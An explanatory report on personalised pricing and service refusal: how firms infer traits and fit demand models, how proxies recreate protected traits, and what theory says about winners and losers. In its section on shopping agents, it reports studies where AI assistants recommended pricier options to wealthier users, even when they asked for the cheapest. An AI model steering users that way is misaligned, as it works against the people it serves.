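# Pricing and refusing service by personal data: how firms do it and why it is hard to regulate

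## What it means to price or refuse by personal data

Pricing by personal data means using information about a customer, such as past purchases, location or credit history, to decide what price to show them. Firms also use this kind of information to decide whether to serve a person at all. A shop with printed price tags can do little of this, but a website or app can show each visitor a different price, and visitors ordinarily don't see the prices shown to others.

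Suppose a woman wants to buy a pram online. The shop's records show that she bought a cot and newborn nappies within the past month, and that she came straight to the site rather than through a price-comparison service. The shop infers that she needs a pram soon and will not look elsewhere, so it shows her a price of $340 where other visitors see $300. According to the law firm McCarter & English, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a similar example, in which a seller recognises a new parent from recent purchases of baby goods. If the woman then asks to pay in instalments, the lender behind the shop's payment plan might check her credit report, find several missed payments on another loan and turn her down.

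The shop estimated how much she would pay, while the lender estimated how much lending to her would cost. Economists and lawmakers treat these estimates very differently, but a customer sees only a price or a refusal and usually cannot tell which kind of estimate the firm used.

### Price discrimination

Economists class the pram's higher price as price discrimination, which means charging different prices for similar products for reasons unrelated to cost. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses this definition. The word "discrimination" does not imply wrongdoing here. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would buy. Consumer surplus is the total, across all buyers, of willingness to pay minus the price paid. Economists usually compare price discrimination with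 a uniform price, which is one price for all customers.

*Privacy, Economics, and Price Discrimination on the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2003) illustrates these terms with a consultant, Charlie, who will write a report only if it earns him at least $1,500. Alice would pay up to $700 for a copy and Bob up to $1,000. If Charlie charges both $700, they both buy and he collects $1,400. At any higher uniform price Alice won't buy, and he collects at most $1,000. Neither is enough, so he doesn't write the report. If he can charge Alice $650 and Bob $950, he collects $1,600, and each buyer gets $50 of surplus.

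This good outcome depends on Charlie's costs. If he had already written the report and another copy cost him nothing, his best uniform price would be $700, which would leave Bob a surplus of $300. Charging Alice $650 and Bob $950 instead would take $250 from Bob and give $200 of it to Charlie and $50 to Alice, without adding a sale.

The economist Arthur Pigou sorted price discrimination into three degrees in 1920:

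- **First degree:** each buyer pays exactly his or her willingness to pay, so Alice pays $700, Bob pays $1,000 and no consumer surplus remains. No seller knows its customers that well, and economists use the case mainly as a benchmark.
- **Second degree:** the seller offers the same menu to everyone, and buyers sort themselves by choosing a quantity or a version. A large box of cinema popcorn costs less per gram than a small one.
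- **Third degree:** the seller charges different prices to different groups, such as students, children or the elderly.

Second-degree schemes need no information about the buyer, but they can be wasteful. Odlyzko gives the example of IBM, which in 1990 sold a cheaper version of a laser printer with an extra chip to slow it down. He also quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who explained in 1849 why some railways left third-class carriages without roofs. A roof would have cost little, but it would have tempted passengers who could afford second class to travel third.

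Personal data matter most for third-degree price discrimination. A student card divides customers into two groups. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Personalised Pricing* that an online profile can divide the students again by neighbourhood and device. Each further division lets the seller set a price closer to what the people in that group would pay, so group pricing approaches first-degree price discrimination but never fully reaches it.

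### Personalised, dynamic and risk-based prices

Personalised pricing means using data about a person or small group to set the price, discount or offer they get. In August 2026 the FTC defined it more narrowly, as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Supermarket loyalty cards are a common example. Gonzaga cites 2012 New York Times reporting that the US chains Safeway and Kroger charged loyal customers more than shoppers who switched between competing brands.

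Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time with supply and demand, while everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. When a ride-hailing app raises fares after a football match, it raises them for every passenger in the neighbourhood. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, in its update on *dynamic pricing* (2025), found the practice mostly where supply cannot quickly adjust and the product loses its value after a certain time, as an airline seat does at take-off. Ticketmaster sold some standing tickets for the rock band Oasis at one price, then released the rest at a much higher one. Because the prices had not adjusted in response to demand, the CMA did not count this as dynamic pricing, though many people called it that.

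In risk-based pricing, a firm charges a person more because it expects that person to cost more to serve. The CFPB's *What is risk-based pricing?*, a guide from the US regulator of consumer finance, gives the example of a borrower who is several payments behind on a mortgage and will often face a higher interest rate on the next loan. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) distinguishes three practices. The agency accepts that prices move with supply and demand, and that prices for credit and insurance "necessarily turn on" details of the individual. It targets the undisclosed use of personal data to set prices where shoppers expect everyone to pay the same.

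Some prices are both risk-based and personalised. *An evaluation of our GIPP remedies* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes how British home and motor insurers used to raise premiums each year for customers who renewed, a practice known as price walking. The premium was risk-based because it reflected the risk of a burglary or a crash. It was also personalised because the yearly increase depended on how long the customer had stayed, and long-standing customers were on average less likely to shop around. Since January 2022 the FCA has required that a renewal price be no higher than the price an equivalent new customer would get. The rule works because insurers constantly quote prices to new customers, which the regulator can use for comparison. *“Price Discrimination” Discrimination* (Gillis, 2025) argues that lenders, too, set rates by borrowers' willingness to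 pay as well as by risk, and that debate about fairness in credit has focused on risk and often overlooked this.

Customers cannot tell from a price alone whether it was personalised. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the fare has risen. The plane may have filled up, or the airline may have recognised her and concluded that she is serious about buying. A regulator who wants to restrict personalised prices but not dynamic ones therefore needs to know the reason for a price, and the seller holds that information.

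### Personal prices behind an unchanged list price

A seller can personalise what people pay without changing the advertised price. The simplest method is to post one price on the website and email each customer a different coupon. In *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing* (January 2025), FTC staff cite a 1996 study by Peter Rossi and colleagues, which found that knowing a single past purchase could raise the revenue from coupons by 50% compared with sending coupons to everyone. Sellers can also personalise fees. Gonzaga notes that the airline AirAsia began testing personalised baggage charges in 2017.

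American private colleges have openly priced this way for decades. According to Odlyzko, published tuition and fees at the more selective ones were about $25,000 a year in 2001. Families could pay in full and keep their finances private. To pay less, they had to give the college detailed financial records, which it used to set aid according to what it thought the parents could afford. At some colleges the aid came to about half of tuition revenue.

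A shop can also change the order in which it displays products, so that a customer it thinks is wealthy sees the expensive prams first. Gonzaga calls this price steering and distinguishes it from personalised pricing, since each pram still has the same price for every customer. The effect on the customer may be much the same.

Sellers have a good reason to prefer discounts to surcharges, because fewer people object to them. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in April 2016, and more than 80% found online price discrimination unacceptable to some degree. When the question described a personal discount, the figure fell to about 65%. In 2000, Coca-Cola dropped the idea of vending machines that charged more in hot weather after news of its experiments angered the public. Odlyzko suggests that the company might have avoided this reaction by describing the machines as charging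 less in the cold. A rule that covered only list prices would miss most of the methods above. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), reads the FTC's proposal as also covering individual coupons, discounts and loyalty incentives.

### Why refusal belongs with pricing

A firm refuses a customer when no price it is allowed to charge would make that customer profitable. Suppose a lender advances $1,000 for a year and spends $50 on funding and administration, so it needs $1,050 back on average. If 5% of similar borrowers repay nothing, the other 95% have to cover the whole sum, and the lender breaks even at an interest rate of about 10.5%. If 20% repay nothing, the break-even rate is about 31%. Under a legal ceiling of 25%, the lender would lose an average of $50 on each loan to the riskier group, so it does better to refuse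 the whole group, including the 80% who would have repaid.

A firm can also set a price ceiling for itself. A shop that charges everyone the same price has reason to refuse a customer whose returns or fraud it expects to cost more than its margin on the sale. Conversely, a lender free to charge riskier borrowers more may refuse fewer people. Any rule that narrows the range of prices can therefore turn some high prices into refusals, which a regulator who looks only at prices will not see.

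US credit law already links refusing people and giving them worse terms. FTC guidance for lenders covers the notices they must give when they make an adverse decision based on a credit report and when they give someone worse terms because of one. Outside credit, firms often have more freedom. Odlyzko mentions landlords who refused to rent to lawyers and won when the lawyers sued.

### From the price tag to "surveillance pricing"

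Individual prices are older than uniform ones. Buyers and sellers commonly haggled until shops began putting price tags on goods in the 1870s, according to the FTC's staff. The change took decades. J.C. Penney, a department store founded in 1902, made its name with low fixed prices while haggling was still standard in stores. Shoppers now take fixed prices for granted, and the FTC's 2026 proposal rests largely on that expectation.

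In September 2000, an Amazon customer named Harter looked up DVDs on two computers, one using his Amazon account and one unknown to the company. He found prices that could differ by more than $10, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*. Computerworld found a *Planet of the Apes* DVD at $64.99 in one web browser and, seconds later, at $74.99 in another. Many customers concluded that Amazon was charging regular customers more.

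Amazon (2000) denied setting prices by personal data and said that it had varied discounts at random between 20% and 40% on 68 titles over five days, to learn how much lower prices raised sales. It refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10, about $21,000 in all, and promised that after any future test every buyer would get the lowest price tried. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told CBS News that Amazon did not use its customer database to set prices, and acknowledged that it had not planned to tell customers about the test.

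The prices that customers found fit Amazon's account and a personalised scheme equally well, and only Amazon's own records could have shown which was true. The two prices in Computerworld's report were 35% and 25% below the DVD's original price of $99.98, both within the stated range. Some customers saw prices fall after they deleted their cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a returning browser. That could also happen under either explanation, because a site that no longer recognises a visitor may assign a new random discount.

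Three years later, Odlyzko asked in a paper why firms were collecting personal data despite strong public opposition when few had made much money from it. He thought the gains from better-aimed advertising, the usual explanation, were too small to account for it. Firms could earn far more from price discrimination. An airline, for example, could charge $200 for one seat and $2,000 for the seat next to it. Personal data help the airline estimate what a traveller will pay, and the name on each ticket stops the holder of a cheap seat from reselling it. Odlyzko did not think managers necessarily had price discrimination in mind. They gathered data in the hope of some profit, and he expected the incentive to lead them to individual prices eventually. He imagined a packet of aspirin that cost $1 for a customer who could prove poverty and $1,000 for Bill Gates or anyone who wished to stay anonymous.

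Car sales offer some support for the link between privacy and price. *Personalized Pricing*, by the economic consultants Antonie, Bruno and colleagues (2025), describes a study in which Black and Hispanic buyers at US dealerships paid about 2% more than white buyers for identical cars. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to factors such as income and education. The gap was absent among people who shopped online, where sellers could not observe such traits.

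Odlyzko's dismissal of advertising as a reason to collect data now looks wrong. By the FTC staff's figures, online advertising in the United States brings in over $225 billion a year, much of it from ads aimed by tracking people's behaviour, and that could explain a great deal of data collection on its own. He also expected price discrimination to grow in concealed forms, such as bundles and loyalty programmes, because the public hates it and the internet makes it easier to catch. That forecast is harder to judge. Gonzaga found few documented cases in 2018, and the FTC wrote in 2026 that the extent of the practice "is not well understood". The lack of documented cases could mean that few firms personalise prices, or that firms are concealing it as Odlyzko predicted.

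The phrase "surveillance pricing" reached a wide public in July 2024. The journalist David Dayen used it in a magazine article on 9 July, and two weeks later the FTC, then under Lina Khan, adopted it for a study of firms that supply pricing tools. Campaigners welcomed the term. The American Economic Liberties Project, in *FTC Begins Crackdown on Dystopian Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2024), objected to companies harvesting personal data to "turn our habits against us", and the word "surveillance" emphasises that harvesting. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, voted for the study but asked in her *Concurring Statement* for neutral wording that did not prejudge the practice. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, businesses and pricing experts have criticised the term too. So has Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025. *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), published by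 Truth on the Market, makes a similar complaint about the FTC's 2022 plan for privacy rules, and traces its "loaded language" to Shoshana Zuboff's writing on "surveillance capitalism".

The FTC under Ferguson switched from "surveillance pricing" to "personalized pricing" in August 2026. Gizmodo, in *Trump’s FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing ‘Personalized Pricing’*, noted that CBS News, PBS and even the advocacy group Consumer Reports used the new term that week, though they may only have been repeating the wording of the announcement they were discussing. The choice of term does not follow party lines, since both Republicans and Democrats said "surveillance pricing" at a Senate hearing earlier that month.

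FTC staff described surveillance pricing in 2025 as broader than personalised pricing, covering the collection of data and the choice of products a person sees as well as the price. For example, a shop might charge everyone the same for each pram but use a new mother's purchase history to show her only the expensive ones. This fits the staff's description of surveillance pricing but falls outside the definition of personalised pricing that the FTC announced in 2026.

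## How a model turns data about a person into a price or a refusal

To set a personal price, a firm has to estimate how likely a customer is to buy at each price it might charge. To decide whether to serve someone, it has to estimate how likely that person is to cost it money. The steps are much the same in both cases. The firm collects records and links them to one person, infers traits from them, estimates demand or risk, chooses a price or a refusal, then checks the results and updates its model. Different people may handle different steps. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) describes a machine-learning team that estimates demand and an optimisation team that uses the estimate to find the most profitable price.

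### Collecting data and inferring traits

Most shops start with their own sales records, such as the cot purchase in the pram example. A customer who buys only with coupons will probably not pay full price. An expensive phone suggests a high income. A customer's location shows how far she is from a rival shop, and her browsing may show whether she is comparing prices.

FTC staff (2025) reviewed documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice, and used hypothetical cases to explain what such tools could do. In one, a shopper picks fast delivery for infant formula, and the retailer infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who may care less about price. In another, a visitor to a betting site moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab, and the site shows a pop-up of popular sporting events.

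A firm also has to recognise a person from one visit to the next. It can do this with a login or a loyalty card, or with cookies if the person has neither. If a visitor blocks cookies, the site can try browser fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its combination of fonts, screen resolution and other settings. Studies that FTC staff cite found fingerprinting code on more than a quarter of leading websites.

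Firms can buy profiles of people they have never dealt with. The FTC alleged that InMarket, a data broker, used location data to sort people into groups such as "parents of preschoolers" and "wealthy and not healthy", which it provided to advertisers. Some purchased data predicts how much a customer will cost the firm instead of how much the customer is willing to pay. Several carmakers, for example, have shared driving records with companies that help insurers set their rates.

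The traits a firm infers are guesses, and often weak ones. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) reports an experiment that used survey answers to predict what 737 people would pay. A model built on questions about risk explained 13.8% of the variation between people, and one built on questions about films 11.4%.

### From a demand curve to a price

The firm next estimates a demand curve, which gives the chance that a customer buys at each price. A common choice is the logistic curve:

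Q = 1/(1 + exp(b(p − v)))

Q is the chance of a purchase at price p, and v is the price at which that chance is one half. b measures how steeply the chance falls as the price rises. Since the firm can't observe one person's willingness to pay, the curve describes everyone with similar records. Half of them would pay more than v and half less.

Suppose a shop sells a baby monitor. Its model might start every visitor at v = $60, then add $25 for a recent cot purchase and $15 for coming straight to the site, so a visitor who did both has v = $100. The shop gets these weights by fitting the curve to past sales. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (2022) fits a logistic curve to 208,085 applications to a US online car lender, using the borrower's features and the price as inputs.

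If the monitor costs the shop c, its expected profit from a visitor is (p − c)Q. Raising the price by a dollar earns an extra dollar with probability Q. It also lowers the chance of a sale by about bQ(1 − Q), and a lost sale costs the shop its margin of p − c. At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss:

Q = (p − c) × bQ(1 − Q)

Dividing both sides by Q and rearranging gives:

p = c + 1/(b(1 − Q))

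Because Q depends on p, a computer tries different prices until the two sides of the equation match. If c = 20 and b = 0.1, an ordinary visitor with v = 60 sees a price of about $52 and has a 69% chance of buying. The new parent with v = 100 sees a price of about $83 and has an 84% chance of buying. The shop expects to earn about $22 from the first visitor and $53 from the second, although both cost it the same to serve.

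A wrong guess costs the shop money. If the shop mistakes the ordinary visitor for a new parent and shows her a price of $83, the chance of a sale drops to 9% and its expected profit falls below $6.

More data can raise profit even when the price hardly changes. With b = 0.1 and v = 60, about 80% of the people who look alike to the shop are willing to pay a maximum of between $38 and $82. Suppose better records let the shop pick out a narrower group with the same v but with b = 0.2, so the range shrinks to between $49 and $71. The best price is still about $52, but the chance of a sale rises to 84% and the expected profit to about $27.

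### Why a firm needs random prices

These prices depend on accurate estimates of v and b, and estimates from old sales records can be badly wrong. For example, a shop might charge $20 for umbrellas on wet days and sell 50, and charge $10 on dry days and sell 10. A model fitted only to prices and sales will associate higher prices with higher sales, so the price it calculates will be even higher. The same error occurs when sales staff give discounts only to hesitant customers, because the records then show low prices alongside few sales.

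Even a firm with plentiful records may be unable to tell which price is best. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives the example of a university shop that buys hoodies for $19 and has sold them at either $20 or $28. It sold an average of 10/9 hoodies a day at $20 and 1/9 at $28. An analyst called Alice assumes that the days at each price were otherwise alike. She estimates that the shop makes a profit of $1.11 a day at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20.

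Bob's model fits the same records exactly, but in his model the shop tended to charge $20 on days when more customers than usual would have paid $28. He estimates $1.07 a day at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28. More records of the same kind could not show who is right, because nobody saw what the shop would have sold at the other price on the same day.

Bertsimas and Kallus also tested historical data on loan interest rates. In some settings but not others, relying on past prices led to measurably worse rates for the lender. Where it did, a method that corrected for the problem recovered 36% to 70% of the lost profit, given certain assumptions about the data.

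A firm avoids the problem by setting some prices at random, so that neither the weather nor a customer's hesitation can influence them. *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2023) gives two conditions for learning personal prices from past data. Similar customers must have seen a range of prices, and no unrecorded factor can have influenced both price and revenue. A randomised test meets both conditions. Amazon's random DVD discounts in 2000 could have supplied such data, whatever the company's purpose. The test must also include enough customers of each type, because a demand curve for the whole market does not show how new parents differ from everyone else.

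The shop still needs random prices after the model goes live. Once every new parent sees $83, the shop stops learning what new parents would do at $60. It can keep learning by showing random prices to a small share of visitors and refitting the model to the results. It can also keep a comparison group on a uniform price to check that personal prices earn more.

### The cut-off for refusing a customer

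To decide whether to refuse a customer, the firm estimates the chance of a loss instead of the chance of a sale. Suppose it loses L with probability q and otherwise earns a margin m. Serving the customer is profitable on average if (1 − q)m is greater than qL, that is, if q is below m/(m + L).

A lender that earns $50 when a borrower repays and loses $950 when she defaults breaks even when the chance of default is 5% (50/1,000), so that is its cut-off. It expects to gain $10 from an applicant with a 4% chance of default and to lose $10 on one with a 6% chance, so it refuses everyone in the 6% group. If it could earn $100 on each repaid loan, the cut-off would rise to about 9.5% and it would accept them.

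A mistaken refusal is harder to discover than a mistaken price. If the shop sets its price for new parents too high, its sales to them fall and the model can adjust. A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model that overestimates the risk of some group may keep doing so indefinitely. The lender can find out by randomly accepting a few applicants it would normally refuse, but it expects to lose money on them.

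### Segments, targeted discounts and learning while selling

The tools that FTC staff reviewed range from prices for a whole group of stores to offers for one person. The narrower the group, the less data the firm has on it. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 possible profiles, so a shop with 10,000 past customers has an average of about ten per profile. Modelers compensate by assuming that a trait such as a recent cot purchase shifts demand by the same amount for everyone, which may be false. Even an "individual" price is set for a profile, so two people with identical records would get the same one.

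Many firms aim discounts at customers who seem likely to leave. FTC staff give the hypothetical case of a pharmacy that sends discount codes to infrequent buyers "at risk" of leaving, but not to regulars, who would buy anyway. The choice depends on how much a discount changes a customer's behaviour. Suppose the pharmacy makes $10 on a sale and is considering a $3 discount. A regular buys 90% of the time without the discount and 92% with it, so offering it cuts expected profit from $9.00 to $6.44. A lapsed customer buys 20% of the time without it and 35% with it, so offering it raises expected profit from $2.00 to $2.45. The model therefore recommends the discount only for the lapsed customer, and the regular pays $3 more.

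Some firms test prices while they sell. They can use bandit algorithms, which try different prices and gradually favour those that earn the most. In one version, Thompson sampling, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible profits for each price. For each new customer, it draws a random value from each range, charges the price with the highest draw, and updates that price's range after the customer buys or leaves. A price with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As sales accumulate, the ranges narrow and the algorithm experiments less. A version that uses personal data keeps separate estimates for different kinds of customer. Two people with identical records can still see different prices because the draws are random.

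### How a model rebuilds a trait it never received

A firm can leave a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, out of its data and still set prices that depend on it. Suppose the baby-monitor shop has 500 customers from group A, each with v = 100, and 500 from group B, each with v = 60. The shop does not know which group a customer belongs to, only whether the customer lives in the north or south of the city and whether they buy a certain food. For each row of this invented table, the shop estimates v as the average among the customers in that row and sets the price with the formula above.

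| What the shop records | Group A | Group B | Average v | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, buys the food | 280 | 20 | $97 | $81 |
| North, does not buy it | 120 | 80 | $84 | $70 |
| South, buys the food | 70 | 80 | $79 | $66 |
| South, does not buy it | 30 | 320 | $63 | $54 |

On average, group A sees a price of about $75 and group B about $60. If the shop had recorded group membership, it would have charged them $83 and $52. Two ordinary facts about each customer were enough to reproduce about half of that gap. Nobody at the shop had to intend this, because the model was fitted only to predict sales. With more traits, the model would separate the groups better, and the prices would move closer to $83 and $52.

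Purchase records can contain information about personal traits such as religion. FTC staff mention that a tool could use combined sales data on goods such as eggs or halal meat to set prices for a group of stores, and halal meat sales partly reflect the religion of the stores' shoppers.

Proxies make it hard to regulate pricing by banning specific inputs. If a regulator banned the shop from using postcodes, the food purchases would still partly separate the groups. Measuring the gap between the groups would require knowing who belongs to each, which the shop in this example never recorded. Laws treat proxies differently from country to country.

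### Language models and shopping agents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can infer traits from ordinary conversation, without a table of data. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a model shop for headphones on behalf of six invented consumers, from a student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile. They assigned each consumer a target willingness to pay between $50 and $500 but did not tell the shopping agent the amount. Another copy of the model read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

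The estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the target. When the agent instead received a budget in dollars and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only $0.21. The agent could keep a number secret, but its questions revealed what kind of shopper it represented. Removing every mention of occupation and lifestyle from the conversations lowered the $1.00 figure only to $0.93. However, the same model played every part, and the researchers chose the targets. The result shows that a model can recognise a type of consumer from dialogue, which is easier than learning what a real person would pay.

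Language models have been less impressive at choosing prices. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had them negotiate the price of car options with simulated buyers. The models closed over 99% of deals, but the best one earned an average of only $6,749, barely more than random offers ($6,572) and less than half as much as a simple rule for making concessions ($14,774). In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models compete with simple pricing programs for 24 simulated customers. The best model earned about twice as much as Thompson sampling, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, but the model also saw the winning offers, while the algorithm learned only from wins and losses. The model captured less than a third of the profit available to a seller with perfect knowledge. Newer models have come out since both tests, so these scores may understate what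 language models can do.

Firms might also ask language models to imitate customers instead of running price tests. *LLM-SAA* (2026) tries this for chocolate sold in the Philippines, and in some versions gives the model six real people's answers as a guide. The method is risky. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that the amount a model would pay for hotel room features differed between models and varied widely with the information about the user in the prompt.

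Customers can have agents too, but an agent that knows its user well may steer them towards expensive products. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of invented users who all made the same request, such as help with travel to a meeting in Chicago. Every user's agent chose from the same list at the same prices. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The largest gap for flights was $198, from Claude Opus 4.8.

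Wealthy people may prefer better seats, so a price gap does not by itself show harm. The gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of about $20. A price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

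Hiding users' finances from the agents removed most of the gap. Hiding their jobs did not, and for GPT-5.5 it widened the gap in health insurance from $122 to $171 a month. These results probably make the problem look easier to fix than it is, because the researchers created users whose wealth, job and neighbourhood varied independently. Real people's jobs and neighbourhoods reflect their wealth, so an agent could infer it even if their finances were hidden. When the agents saw only users' emails, the gap for flights was still about a third as large as with the full profile.

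If the seller and the buyer both use agents, the agents may fail to agree on a price even under the same rule. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses a case in which each agent must leave the buyer a set share of the product's value. If the share is 20%, a seller's agent that estimates the product is worth $100 to the buyer offers it at $80. If the buyer's agent estimates that it is worth $90, it can pay at most $72, and there is no sale.

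AI assistants can still save their users money. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day while sellers kept their prices and fees fixed, and $8.70 once sellers adjusted them. Customers without assistants paid about $0.40 more, a difference that could be due to chance. But the sellers could not see who had an assistant, so they could not charge the two groups differently.

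## Economic theory: who gains and who loses from individual prices

A monopolist, a seller with no competitors, cannot earn less by knowing more about its customers, because it can ignore what it knows. Its customers may gain or lose from this.

### Ten customers and one seller

Suppose a product costs the seller nothing to supply. Five customers would pay up to $100 for it and five would pay up to $40. The most profitable uniform price is $100, which brings in $500, compared with $400 at a price of $40. At $100, five people go without and the other five pay exactly what the product is worth to them, so consumer surplus is zero.

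If the seller knows the most each person would pay, it charges five people $100 and five people $40 and collects $700. Everyone gets the product, but consumer surplus is still zero.

Now suppose the seller's data are less exact. The seller can identify two of the high-value customers but can't tell the other three from the five low-value ones. Charging this mixed group $40 brings in $320, while charging $100 brings in only $300, so the seller charges $40. The two identified customers pay $100. Revenue is $520, everyone gets the product, and nobody pays more than under the uniform price. Three high-value customers save $60 each, so consumer surplus is $180.

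The result changes if only three customers have the high value and seven have the low one. The best uniform price is then $40, which gives the three high-value customers a total surplus of $180. A seller with perfect information takes all of it. Rough data can do more damage. If the data lump the three high-value customers with four of the others, the seller earns $300 from that group at $100 and $280 at $40, so it charges $100 and four people go without. Compared with the uniform price, the seller gains $20 and consumers lose $180.

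| Customers | What the seller knows | Revenue | People served | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 high, 5 low | Nothing | $500 | 5 | $0 |
| 5 high, 5 low | Everything | $700 | 10 | $0 |
| 5 high, 5 low | Groups of 3 high + 5 low, and 2 high | $520 | 10 | $180 |
| 3 high, 7 low | Nothing | $400 | 10 | $180 |
| 3 high, 7 low | Everything | $580 | 10 | $0 |
| 3 high, 7 low | Groups of 3 high + 4 low, and 3 low | $420 | 6 | $0 |

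### How the data sort people

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that a monopolist's data can lead to any combination of profit and consumer surplus within three limits, depending on how the data sorts customers into groups. Consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, profit cannot fall below what the best uniform price would earn, and the two together cannot exceed the product's total value to consumers minus the cost of supplying it.

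With five customers of each kind, profit must be at least $500, and profit and consumers' gains together are at most $700, so consumers can get up to $200. The split above gives them only $180 because reaching $200 would require putting a fraction of a customer in the cheaper group. With three high-value customers and seven low-value ones, profit must be at least $400 and the total is at most $580. Consumers already get the remaining $180 at the uniform price, so no data could help them as a group. The same holds for any monopolist whose uniform price already serves everyone.

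The paper also gives a method for finding the grouping that is best for consumers. The first group contains everyone with the lowest value, plus enough higher-value customers that the seller is only just willing to keep the price low. The next group is formed in the same way from the people who remain, starting with those who have the next-lowest value. Bergemann and colleagues apply a method like this to a market in which equal numbers of people value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. The best uniform price for the seller is $3, and two-fifths of the people don't buy. With the new groups, people pay $1, $2 or $3. Everyone buys, consumer surplus doubles, and profit stays the same.

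The theorem assumes that each person buys at most one unit and that data can sort people in any way. It does not imply that a seller would choose the grouping that consumers like best, and a seller with complete data would not. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might release its data to sellers in a form that helps consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. The company would have to treat identical people differently, as in the example, where three of the $100 customers pay $40 and two pay $100. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’*, found an error in a side claim that one fixed price per group can always replace random prices, and proposed a new definition to repair it.

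In practice, customers of the same type still differ in what they would pay, and Pigou analysed groups like this. Suppose a larger group has 100 people whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to $100, and a smaller group has 60 people spread evenly from zero to $60. The most profitable single price is $40, and 80 people buy. A seller that can tell the groups apart charges the larger one $50 and the smaller one $30. It still makes 80 sales, but ten people in the larger group who value the product at $40 to $50 stop buying, and ten in the smaller group who value it at $30 to $40 start. The seller gains $200. The larger group loses $550 and the smaller one gains $250, so consumers lose $300 overall.

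Personal prices can help in the ten-customer market because a uniform price of $100 excludes the whole low-value group, whereas in Pigou's case both groups already buy at the uniform price. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) extends his result to a wider family of demand curves, for which any extra data a monopolist gets lowers consumer surplus.

Farboodi and colleagues asked when a regulator could be sure that more data would always help or always hurt, whatever the firm already knows. A regulator needs that assurance because it can hardly monitor what a firm does with data once the firm has them. The conditions are strict, including that every consumer type's demand must be a mixture of the same two basic demand curves. They also found that there is no guarantee in either direction in markets close to the one that Bergemann and colleagues studied, where data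 can reveal almost exactly what each person would pay.

### Competing sellers

Personal pricing can leave competing firms worse off. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed this in 1988 with a model of two firms. In a simple example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers living evenly along it. A customer would pay $10 to avoid walking the whole street, and the product costs the shops nothing. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both charge $10. Either could win customers in the middle with a lower price, but it would have to give the same discount to the people next door.

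With personal prices, each shop can cut its price only for distant customers. The far shop will go as low as zero to win a customer who lives a quarter of the way along the street. She would pay $5 to avoid the longer trip, so the near shop can charge her at most $5. Someone next door to a shop still pays $10, and someone in the middle pays almost nothing. The average price falls to $5, so profits halve, and no customer pays more than before. Both firms would earn more if neither personalised its prices, but each does so anyway. Distance can also stand for taste, such as a liking for one brand.

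Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, tested how far this result extends. If more people live near the middle of the street than near the ends, the shops compete harder for them and the uniform price falls below $10. The personal prices stay the same, so people near the ends now pay more than they would under a uniform price. Consumers as a group still gain from personal prices if everyone would buy at the uniform price and relatively few people strongly prefer one firm.

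Personal pricing can hurt consumers as a group when a uniform price would leave many of them buying nothing. Rhodes and Zhou simulated markets with two firms and three patterns of taste. Personal pricing hurt consumers once the uniform price excluded about 18%, 24% or 29% of them, depending on the pattern. One reason is that when products are expensive to make, many people value only one firm's product above its cost. That firm is in effect a monopolist for them, and personal pricing lets it charge each of them the most they would pay.

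The people who pay most are not necessarily the richest. Suppose two hotels each spend $80 on a guest. A traveller who would pay $500 for either gets a room for about $80, because the hotels undercut each other. Another traveller, who would pay $300 for one and $100 for the other, pays $280 for the preferred hotel, because the other can offer a gain of only $20 without losing money.

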